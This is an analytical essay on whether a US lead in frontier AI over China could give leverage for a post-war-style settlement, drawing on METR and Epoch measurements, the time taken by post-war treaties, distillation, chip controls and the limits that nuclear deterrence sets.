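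Tests also become less precise as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or more, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A few months later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the range. METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours because only five of its tasks take that long or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, had predicted that the margins of error would be too wide to show whether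 Mythos was better than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. METR could still tell that Mythos was very good, but its test could no longer measure the size of a lead, which is what two governments would be bargaining over.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released, and these may be their strongest. Even released models can do more than a foreign analyst would see. For the Kimi comparison, the British and American testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, which a Chinese laboratory with an ordinary account could not do. With the safeguards on, the models would have refused some of the tasks.

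Governments may not know much about their own side either. Graylin says that neither Washington nor Beijing knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. Unlike the Japanese leaders in Fearon's example, who knew how good their army was, a Chinese negotiator in December 2024 might have understated China's position without meaning to.

The people who know how large the lead is have reasons to distort it. Executives at Chinese laboratories say that American chip controls hurt them badly, while Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile. Anthropic suspects that the officials are trying to influence American policy. American laboratories have mixed motives too, since they want investors to think their lead is large and Congress to think it could easily be lost.

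Even a reliable score would be a poor measure of power. In 1945 generals had just spent years learning what a given number of bombers or divisions could do. Today's generals have no comparable experience from which to judge how much more a model can do if it scores 78 per cent on PortBench instead of 44.

### Mythos and the unreleased mathematician

A laboratory can get around these problems by showing what its system does. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to let them repair their software. Outsiders could check the claim, because a software maker can tell whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic says that the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in a month with Mythos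 than in all of 2025.

People in China noticed the launch of Mythos, and one security analyst there compared his country to a side still sharpening its swords while its opponent had set up a Gatling gun. Analysts thought the launch added to the pressure on the two governments to talk, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. In Beijing that May, Trump put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi for the first time. Before their September meeting, officials in Beijing worried that someone could use Mythos and similar American models against China, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*.

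This is the best evidence so far that showing an AI lead can affect diplomacy, but the effect was small. American officials said before the May summit that substantive commitments were unlikely. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander advised limiting the resulting dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and excluding export controls and access to American models. Those are the things a leader would negotiate over if it wanted to use its lead for bargaining.

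It is also unclear how much of China's interest came from feeling weaker. When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the May agenda, it pointed out that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had both found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Criminals could use tools like these against either country, which gives both a reason to cooperate whoever is ahead.

Graylin thinks any such advantage fades quickly. He notes that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched Mythos on some cybersecurity tests. But GPT-5.5 is American too, so this shows only that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that the American lead over China in cybersecurity lasted longer.

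OpenAI gave a different kind of demonstration in October 2026, when it published mathematics by an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that found it, so OpenAI could offer evidence about the model without releasing it. But a finished proof does not show how often the model failed or how much computing it used. A defence ministry also cannot learn from a proof what the model could do to its networks, whereas any general could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

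### The cost of showing a lead

A leader gets no leverage from its best system if it keeps the system hidden, but it may lose some of its lead by revealing it. Aschenbrenner's plan faces this choice because it relies on China accepting a deal once China knows it cannot win.

Releasing a model is the most convincing way to show what it can do, since anyone can try it, but it also makes the model easiest to copy. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with American models to train their own models through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, has made the same charge against Moonshot, and The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit it. Graylin doubts that distillation explains most Chinese progress. He points out that laboratories everywhere distil one another's models, and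 that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. Even if he is right, a follower that can query the leader's model all day has an advantage over Stalin's physicists, who learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work but had no American bomb to study.

Keeping a model private reduces leakage but doesn't stop it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that rivals learn from a company's published papers and from researchers they hire away from it. Unauthorised people have reportedly gained access to Mythos. A government could impose much tighter security, but the AI Futures Project expects this to slow the research. If the government moved researchers to a military base and took away their phones, many would quit.

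A demonstration can also invite sabotage, since a public display of a much better system would help a rival decide when to strike.

The leader could try to reveal less than the full model. It could publish results, as OpenAI did, or let outsiders test the system under supervision, much as American officials tested models jointly with Britain. Chinese testers could bring their own problems to an American data centre and watch the model solve them without getting a copy. But they would not know whether the Americans were using far more computing than they could sustain in normal use, and their choice of problems would reveal what worried them. These difficulties are smaller than those of handing over the model, and a leader that meant to bargain would probably have to accept some of them.

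Making the lead visible would not be enough for a deal, because states must also trust each other to keep it. Fearon gives this lack of trust as his other main reason that bargains fail. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies his argument to superintelligence, considers distrust the greater danger.

### One field or many

In 1945 the United States made more than half of the world's manufactured goods and sold more than a third of the world's exports, according to the National WWII Museum. A popular history excerpted by Far Outliers (2024) calls the country the world's granary and industrial workshop.

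The United States today produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, and China has replaced it as the largest manufacturer. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, according to *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

Compute is the exception. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. An analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. On these numbers, America is more dominant in AI chips now than it was in manufacturing in 1945.

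But American companies divide those chips among themselves. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world total and OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent. If China gathered two-thirds of its chips into one national project, that project would have 10 per cent of the world's compute. The group expects the largest American project to have 15 to 20 per cent, so its advantage over the Chinese project would be much smaller than America's national advantage over China.

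Breadth gives a state more to trade in a negotiation. Fearon thinks that most disputes allow some compromise, since governments can link one issue to another or compensate each other for concessions. In 1945 the United States could do this with almost anyone. It could offer dollars to Britain, food to countries that were short of it and troops to protect Western Europe, and ask for trade rules in return. A country that was strong only in AI could still trade access to its models and chips, but it would have little to offer a government that had decided to do without them.

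A broad advantage is also harder to offset. Stalin could offset the bomb with the Red Army because the United States, though strong elsewhere, had too few soldiers in Europe. China can counter pressure over chips in a similar way. CFR notes that Nvidia relies heavily on China for critical minerals, and that both governments now use such chokepoints against each other. If Washington threatened to withhold chips and Beijing threatened to withhold minerals, they might agree to lift both threats without setting any rules for AI.

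The United States would still have its navy and the dollar. An AI lead would add to those strengths, but the lead would have to spread widely to restore the country to anything like the position it held in 1945.

### How an AI lead could spread

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could widen the economic gap between countries. Its title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest. The paper calls AI's future effects uncertain and concentrates on what economists can measure now.

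The most direct route is for businesses to use AI to produce more. Late in 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 per cent a year for a decade, which would add up to about 20 per cent. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less, a gain of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. The difference between the two measures is too small to explain the gap between the estimates. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear in the economy.

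Even Anthropic's estimate is modest by the standards of the 1940s. American national output rose by 125 per cent in money terms between 1940 and 1944, according to American Heritage. The country made no synthetic rubber in 1939 and 820,000 tons in 1945. Production grew this fast because the government was buying on an enormous scale and because the Depression had left workers and factories idle.

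Companies take up AI more slowly. They have to train staff and reorganise their work, and some prefer to wait because the technology keeps changing. When the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 per cent did not use AI and only 7 per cent used it significantly. Firms most often blamed a lack of skills.

AI could also speed up research. Anthropic expects it to shorten development in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in all of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, already helps researchers look for drugs. But scientists still have to run experiments and test drugs on patients. Experiments can limit the pace of research even when they run on computers. The AI Futures Project models a case in which AI multiplies the number of top AI researchers by a thousand,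 and finds that progress becomes only 25 times faster because the researchers run short of compute.

Robots might turn AI into physical production, which counted most in 1945. In that case, an American lead in models could help China more than the United States, since China installs more robots and has more factories to put them in. China would need models good enough to run the robots, but not necessarily the world's best.

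Armed forces also face delays. Graylin says that certifying a model for classified work in the United States can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of the recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. He thinks that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new capability to deploy it in weeks. If the reports about Iran are accurate, the American military does not yet adopt new models that quickly.

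### Adoption or the frontier?

Graylin concludes that the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one with the best model. The writer Dan Wang makes a related argument in an essay quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one reaches superintelligence, just as other countries followed America to the bomb. He wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and help companies use AI. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes him, replies that coming first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but that coming second mattered less in the Cold War.

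The evidence on adoption partly supports Graylin and Wang. CFR describes a country's use of AI as fairly independent of whether it develops AI. It cites a Microsoft report that ranked the United States twenty-fourth in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which leads in building models. An American lead at the frontier would therefore not automatically extend to the wider economy.

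Anthropic thinks the capability of the best models matters most, because it drives military change and helps determine whose products people buy. It concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them around the world. The AI Futures Project puts even more weight on capability, because it expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years. If that happens, a small advantage in compute could matter far more than how widely offices use AI.

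The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. A factory loses little by scheduling deliveries with last year's model. But in a cyberattack, a small difference between models can decide whether the attacker gets in. Kimi K3 failed on all 41 of the hardest attacks, which suggests that China could not yet make up for a weaker model in that field by using it more widely.

Power from adopting AI would be easier for a negotiator to prove, because it would appear in output and exports, as American strength did in 1945. But it would take years to build, and China would be adopting AI at the same time. An advantage at the frontier could come much sooner, but the United States would then be trying to bargain with a lead in a few fields, such as hacking, where showing its full strength would help China defend itself.

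## Would there be enough time to negotiate?

A lead in frontier AI would also have to last until two governments had reached an agreement and put it into effect. The main agreements of the post-war order took between ten months and four and a half years to go from first proposal to legal force. Most estimates put the American lead over China at well under a year.

### How long the post-war agreements took

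| Agreement | First draft or proposal | Agreed | In force | Months in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods | September 1941 (Keynes's draft) | July 1944 | December 1945 | 51 |
| United Nations Charter | October 1944 (joint draft by the main allies) | June 1945 | October 1945 | 12 |
| Marshall aid | June 1947 (Marshall's speech) | April 1948 | April 1948 | 10 |
| North Atlantic Treaty | March 1948 (secret American, British and Canadian talks) | April 1949 | August 1949 | 17 |
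| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (American draft) | July 1968 | March 1970 | 55 |

These starting dates make the negotiations seem shorter than they were. American officials were drafting a charter for the United Nations by 1943, and Ireland first proposed stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958.

Marshall aid was the quickest because it mainly needed a vote in Congress, and the other governments stood to receive money. The countries that drafted the Charter were allies still fighting a war together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the most in common with an AI settlement, because the United States and the Soviet Union were its main drafters and it dealt with a dangerous technology. It also took the longest. The two governments spent more than a year on whether West Germany might share control of NATO's nuclear weapons.

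American negotiators could tolerate delays because their country's economic predominance lasted so long. Most of the postwar settlement did not depend on the atomic monopoly, which ended after four years and which Graylin cites as a warning that technological leads soon disappear. Negotiators had written the Bretton Woods agreements before the first atomic test, and Western Europe wanted dollars, food and protection in the late 1940s. The North Atlantic Treaty came into force on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, and remained in force after the monopoly ended. The dollar stayed at the centre of the monetary system until 1971.

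Such a long period of predominance also gave the United States time to try again after a failure. When sterling convertibility collapsed in 1947, it could follow with Marshall aid, and then with the European Payments Union in 1950. A country whose advantage lasted only months would probably get one attempt. An AI lead resembles the atomic monopoly in that respect, though it may be much shorter.

### Estimates of the lead

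The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into one score. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch measures the gap using models' release dates. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out.

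*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as an American model from four months earlier, and in the simulated attack it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

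| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months through 2028 | AI Futures Project | A forecast of China's lag, made for a scenario and based largely on compute |
| 7 months on average | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models against best American ones since 2023 |
| 4 months on average | Epoch AI | Best open models against best closed ones since January 2026 |
| 4–7 months | AISI | Two open models against closed ones, in hacking only |
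| 39 points, or 2.7% | Stanford's AI Index, cited by Rogelberg | Gap in Arena scores between the best American and Chinese models, March 2026 |
| 12–24 months | Anthropic | A lead that might be possible by 2028 if the United States and its allies act |

The Stanford figure is a score and can't be converted into months. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. On the usual scale for such rankings, a lead of 39 points means people choose the higher-ranked model about 56 per cent of the time. That may be a small difference in conversation, but it doesn't show how long China would need to match the American model at harder work.

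Anthropic's figure is a target that depends on Washington closing off smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Even that may be only just enough, because ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work at all, which is near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A growing American advantage in chips could stretch the lead further.

### Open models and national leads

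Two of these estimates are about open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Closed models are available only through their developers, if at all. American companies release open models too, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed, so the lag between open and closed models doesn't measure the lag between countries.

China's lag and the lag of open models are close at the moment because the best open models are Chinese. In Epoch's data from the spring of 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so China was no further behind than open models were. Epoch's average lags for the two probably differ because the average for China goes back to 2023.

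If Chinese laboratories kept their best work private, as Anthropic reports they have begun to do, their open models could fall a year behind the frontier while the Chinese government used something much closer to it. An American negotiator who judged the lead by the open models would overestimate it, and might think there was plenty of time to negotiate.

Converting test scores into a lead in months is difficult even for a single pair of models. Scores jump from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three solutions: comparing the Chinese model with the American model that scored just above it, comparing it with the one that scored just below it, or drawing smooth lines through both countries' results and measuring the distance between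 them in months. scaling01 prefers the smooth lines, which CAISI also uses.

Estimates of the lag can vary a lot with the measure and the test used. Epoch found a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 points. That gap is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost half compared with private ones, though its data are imperfect. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 overall matched an American model from six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one from four months earlier.

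The gap may now be growing. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported estimates of a gap of up to nine months, as Chinese laboratories lost access to rented American chips and found distillation harder.

### How a lead erodes

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. They can see which methods worked and skip the ones that failed. They can also wait a few months and buy training data for far less than American laboratories paid when it was new.

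Knowledge also spreads through published papers and through researchers who change jobs. The AI Futures Project thinks such leaks explain why all the big companies are within about a year of each other.

Movement of staff between the two countries is probably a smaller leak. Rogelberg cites a Hoover Institution report that about a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had studied at American institutions and that most of them went back to China. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did.

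Theft could be much more sudden. If spies copied the weights of a finished model, China would have that model the same day, without training it. China would still need chips to run the model and to build the next one. For this reason, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals American secrets and weights but never quite catches up.

Restricted chips also reach China despite American export controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was possible because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Commerce Department's rules of November 2026 are meant to stop this. The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement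 could determine how long the American lead lasts. If enforcement is weak, it expects a slight lead in 2027 that almost disappears by 2030. If enforcement is strong, it expects a large lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond.

Distillation has probably helped China most. It works best when the stronger model shows its reasoning as well as its answers. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk uses, estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, or half. The estimate rests on little evidence, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, though other estimates are similar.

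American companies have begun to defend themselves by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Coding is especially hard to protect because a model that edits files on a customer's computer has to send the customer its edits. A distiller can record those edits and run the finished program to see whether it works.

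A laboratory that learns by following the leader can stay close behind but cannot overtake it that way. This helps explain why the American lead has been short but has lasted since 2023.

### Six months or twenty-four

A lead lasts long enough for a settlement only if

recognition + negotiation + implementation < the time the lead lasts.

Recognition is the time both governments need to accept that the lead exists and matters. Implementation is the time from signature until the terms restrain both sides. Implementation has to be included because a follower that has signed can carry on as before until inspections begin, and it can catch up in that time.

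Testers can assess a new model quickly, as CAISI did when it finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. Governments are slower to respond. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI. The table assumes three months for recognition and bases the lengths of the other stages on the post-war agreements.

| If the talks went as fast as those on | Recognition | Negotiation | Coming into force | Total | With a 6-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
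|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the United Nations Charter | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 9 months too slow | 9 months to spare |
| the North Atlantic Treaty | 3 | 13 | 4 | 20 | 14 months too slow | 4 months to spare |
| the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 | 35 | 20 | 58 | 52 months too slow | 34 months too slow |

A six-month lead is too short even at the fastest pace. A 24-month lead is enough if China and the United States negotiate about as quickly as wartime or Cold War allies did, but they are rivals, and at the pace rivals negotiate it is far too short. The table also understates how long implementation could take. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed its first members up to two years after it came into force to get their inspection agreements working, and an AI settlement might require finding and counting chips all over the world.

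The spare months would help less than they seem to, because the follower's position improves during the talks. By the fifteenth month of a 24-month lead, China would be nine months from matching what the United States had at the start, and it could benefit just by asking for another round of meetings. Similarly, Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb throughout the six months of talks on the Baruch Plan.

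All this assumes that American leverage comes from one particular capability, such as a system that can break into almost any network, which China would also have once the lead ran out. If China cared more about always being a step behind, the United States could keep its leverage for as long as it stayed ahead. But it has stayed ahead since 2023 without getting a settlement, so China has evidently been able to tolerate being a few months behind so far.

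### When a few months could be a long way

A lead in months is a good guide to the gap in capability only if progress is steady. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI systems so fast that years of progress would take months or less. If research went 25 times faster, as in the AI Futures Project's extreme case, a six-month lead would equal twelve and a half years of progress at the ordinary speed, and a one-month lead about two years.

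A country only six months behind might then be helpless, and would have much more reason to accept terms. But its diplomats would still have only six months, and ministers could not meet more often or legislatures vote faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello. If recognition took three months, more than six years of ordinary progress would happen in that time. By the time both governments had understood one system, the leader would have a quite different one. A treaty that named particular capabilities or set limits on training could be out of date before anyone signed it.

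Acceleration would therefore give the leader more leverage but less opportunity to use it in negotiation. The leader might also delay negotiating, since its position would be far stronger with each month that passed.

The evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development is mixed. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026. He thinks AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He can see unreleased models, but he also runs a company that benefits when people think its models are powerful. AISI has no such interest, and it saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing when Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared in April.

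On the other hand, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. That is much faster than the 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, but it does not look like an explosion. The index covers many skills, so it may not show a jump in one of them, and it would include an unreleased model late or never. The effects in the world could also be growing faster than the score, since each point may not be worth the same. Still, an intelligence explosion ought to bend the line upwards before long, and that hasn't happened in the models outsiders can test.

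The length of the lead also depends on when the crucial period comes. The AI Futures Project expects it in 2027 and 2028, when China will still be short of good chips. If it came in the 2030s, China might be making plenty of its own.

### Three ways to save time

The obvious remedy is to negotiate before anyone has a decisive lead. Advance planning helped keep the Bretton Woods conference to three weeks. Experts could agree now, without waiting for the balance of power to change, on what counts as an AI chip, how inspectors would measure a training run and which accidents a government must report. Some of the implementation could start early too. The AI Futures Project cites a recommendation from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the US government spend $12 million on a registry of AI chips and random checks on where they are. These measures are meant to catch smugglers,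 but a treaty would need the same records.

In early talks, though, the leader would not yet have the leverage of a clear lead, and Aschenbrenner thinks China would agree to serious limits only after it had clearly lost. He may be right about the final concessions. But bargaining early also has an advantage, because a government that does not know whether it will end up ahead has a reason to want rules that protect whoever is behind.

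A short interim agreement could preserve the status quo while negotiators worked on a longer one. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been arguing about a nuclear test ban since 1958. In the summer of 1963, they finished a treaty in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. Underground testing continued for decades. The 1972 Interim Agreement, which limited the superpowers' missile launchers, was meant to last only five years but took two and a half years to negotiate.

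In AI, an interim agreement would help most if it froze the largest training runs in both countries, because the gap would then stay about the same while the talks continued. But the follower would be agreeing to remain behind, and the leader would be relying on inspections that did not yet exist. An agreement that was easier to reach, such as a promise to report accidents, would not stop the lead from shrinking.

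AI could shorten the drafting. A model can compare long texts in minutes, look for trades across dozens of issues and search a draft for ways to cheat. It could later help inspectors go through chip records and satellite pictures. But much of the time goes on other steps. Even if AI cut the Charter's eight months of negotiation to nothing, recognition and ratification at the Charter's pace would still take seven months, a month longer than a six-month lead.

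Each government would also have to decide whose AI system to trust. Chinese diplomats could hardly show their negotiating position to an American system. They could check the text with a Chinese system, but if that system were weaker, it might miss a loophole that an American one had found, which would put the country behind in AI at a disadvantage in the negotiations.

### Slowing down

The last remedy is for the leader to slow its own progress. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt, so that safety work has time to keep up. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman,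 the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

The time for the first two steps comes out of the lead. Qian quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than the lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Suppose American laboratories would take 14 months to reach some dangerous level of capability and Chinese ones would take 21, so the lead is seven months. At half speed, the Americans would take 28 months, but the Chinese would still get there in 21. The world would have gained only seven months, and the United States would no longer be ahead. If the rival keeps its pace, slowing down alone can't gain more time than the lead.

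An extra year or two therefore requires either a lead of that length or China's cooperation. That is why Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation and theft. A lead that long is close to what Anthropic calls attainable, and roughly two to three times what the United States has had, judging by Epoch's average.

ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that China would keep its pace if American laboratories slowed down, because Chinese laboratories would then have less to copy. In the example, if their speed fell by a quarter, they too would take 28 months, and the delay would be 14 months instead of seven. The size of that slowdown is invented, but ChinaTalk gives reasons to expect one. Each step in capability also takes several times more compute than the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than one might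 expect. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated AI research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

It expresses more confidence about a different policy, in which companies keep building models at full speed but wait longer to release them. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait as well, and the true gap might even grow. But the policy would not delay the arrival of dangerous systems inside American laboratories. It would also make the lead harder for China to see, and so harder to use in negotiation.

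If China kept its own pace, every month by which the United States slowed down would shorten its lead by a month. With a lead of 24 months, it could slow down by 12 and reach a decisive capability a year later, with a lead of 12 months. That would be too short for a settlement even at the Charter's pace, unless much of the negotiation had taken place during the extra year. Slowing down would give the United States more time to negotiate before the breakthrough and less time after it. That would be a good exchange unless China refused to negotiate seriously until it had lost.

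Neither government seems keen to negotiate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea and that Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei continued the argument in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

It is also unclear when an American government would feel far enough ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, nobody gave her a clear number, and she concluded that the implicit answer was always a larger lead. The same reasoning could keep delaying serious negotiations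 with China, much as confidence in the atomic monopoly delayed them with the Soviet Union.

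## Could an AI lead compel a rival in ways that America could not in 1945?

In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, most of the world's gold and more than half of its manufacturing. It still could not get a ruined Soviet Union to sign the agreements it wanted. China today is far richer than Stalin's Soviet Union and has nuclear weapons of its own. An AI lead could compel China only if it gave the United States some power that it lacked in 1945. It might do so by defeating China's nuclear deterrent, by letting the American economy leave China's far behind, or by making American chips and AI services too valuable for China to lose.

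### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a decisive AI lead to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be worth as much as the coalition's advantage.

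But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, while China has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome that too. Better sensors might find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

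Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that such weapons might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most disputes but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure all at once might provide this level of advantage. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation, and other countries would be at its mercy. This is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

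Military dominance over the chief rival below the nuclear level would be new, since the Red Army greatly outnumbered Western forces in Europe after 1945. How much it would help in a negotiation depends on what the United States wants. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country losing on the battlefield can therefore still outbid an opponent that cares less.

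Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy. Yet American superiority has had no noticeable effect on its nuclear programme. He thinks a country with a large AI advantage might seize or defend marginal territory, but could not safely force a nuclear power to give way on something vital. If China's leaders came to see frontier AI as vital to their survival, as Aschenbrenner expects, they could use nuclear threats to resist a demand to stop building it.

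The United States would need a strategic monopoly to overcome this problem. Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI would have to bring a sudden or extremely rapid leap in military power, because other states could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The leap would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

### Would enough weapons survive?

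A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the second condition is so demanding. It gives the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the attacker's loss from making the attempt itself. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize would have to be worth at least 1,020 if the chance of success were 50 per cent, about 122 if it were 90 per cent, and about 20 if it were 99 per cent. An attacker would therefore need good grounds for being almost sure of success.

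Fearon doubts that any AI could supply those grounds. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. An AI could simulate it, but the simulation would rest on assumptions nobody could check. Hackers might disable the enemy's command system instead, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

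He is even more doubtful about a perfect missile defence. The enemy could add decoys or use missiles that change course at random. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or hide them at sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

AI would help the side hiding its weapons as well as the side looking for them. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes underwater drones that could imitate a submarine's signature, and systems that could slip fake images into a satellite feed. It concludes that a decisive advantage in this contest might be brief and hard to recognise at the time. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued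 that AI could give a country only limited dominance as long as its rivals could still strike back with nuclear weapons.

Pimpale (2026), however, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a successful first strike possible. Such a strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

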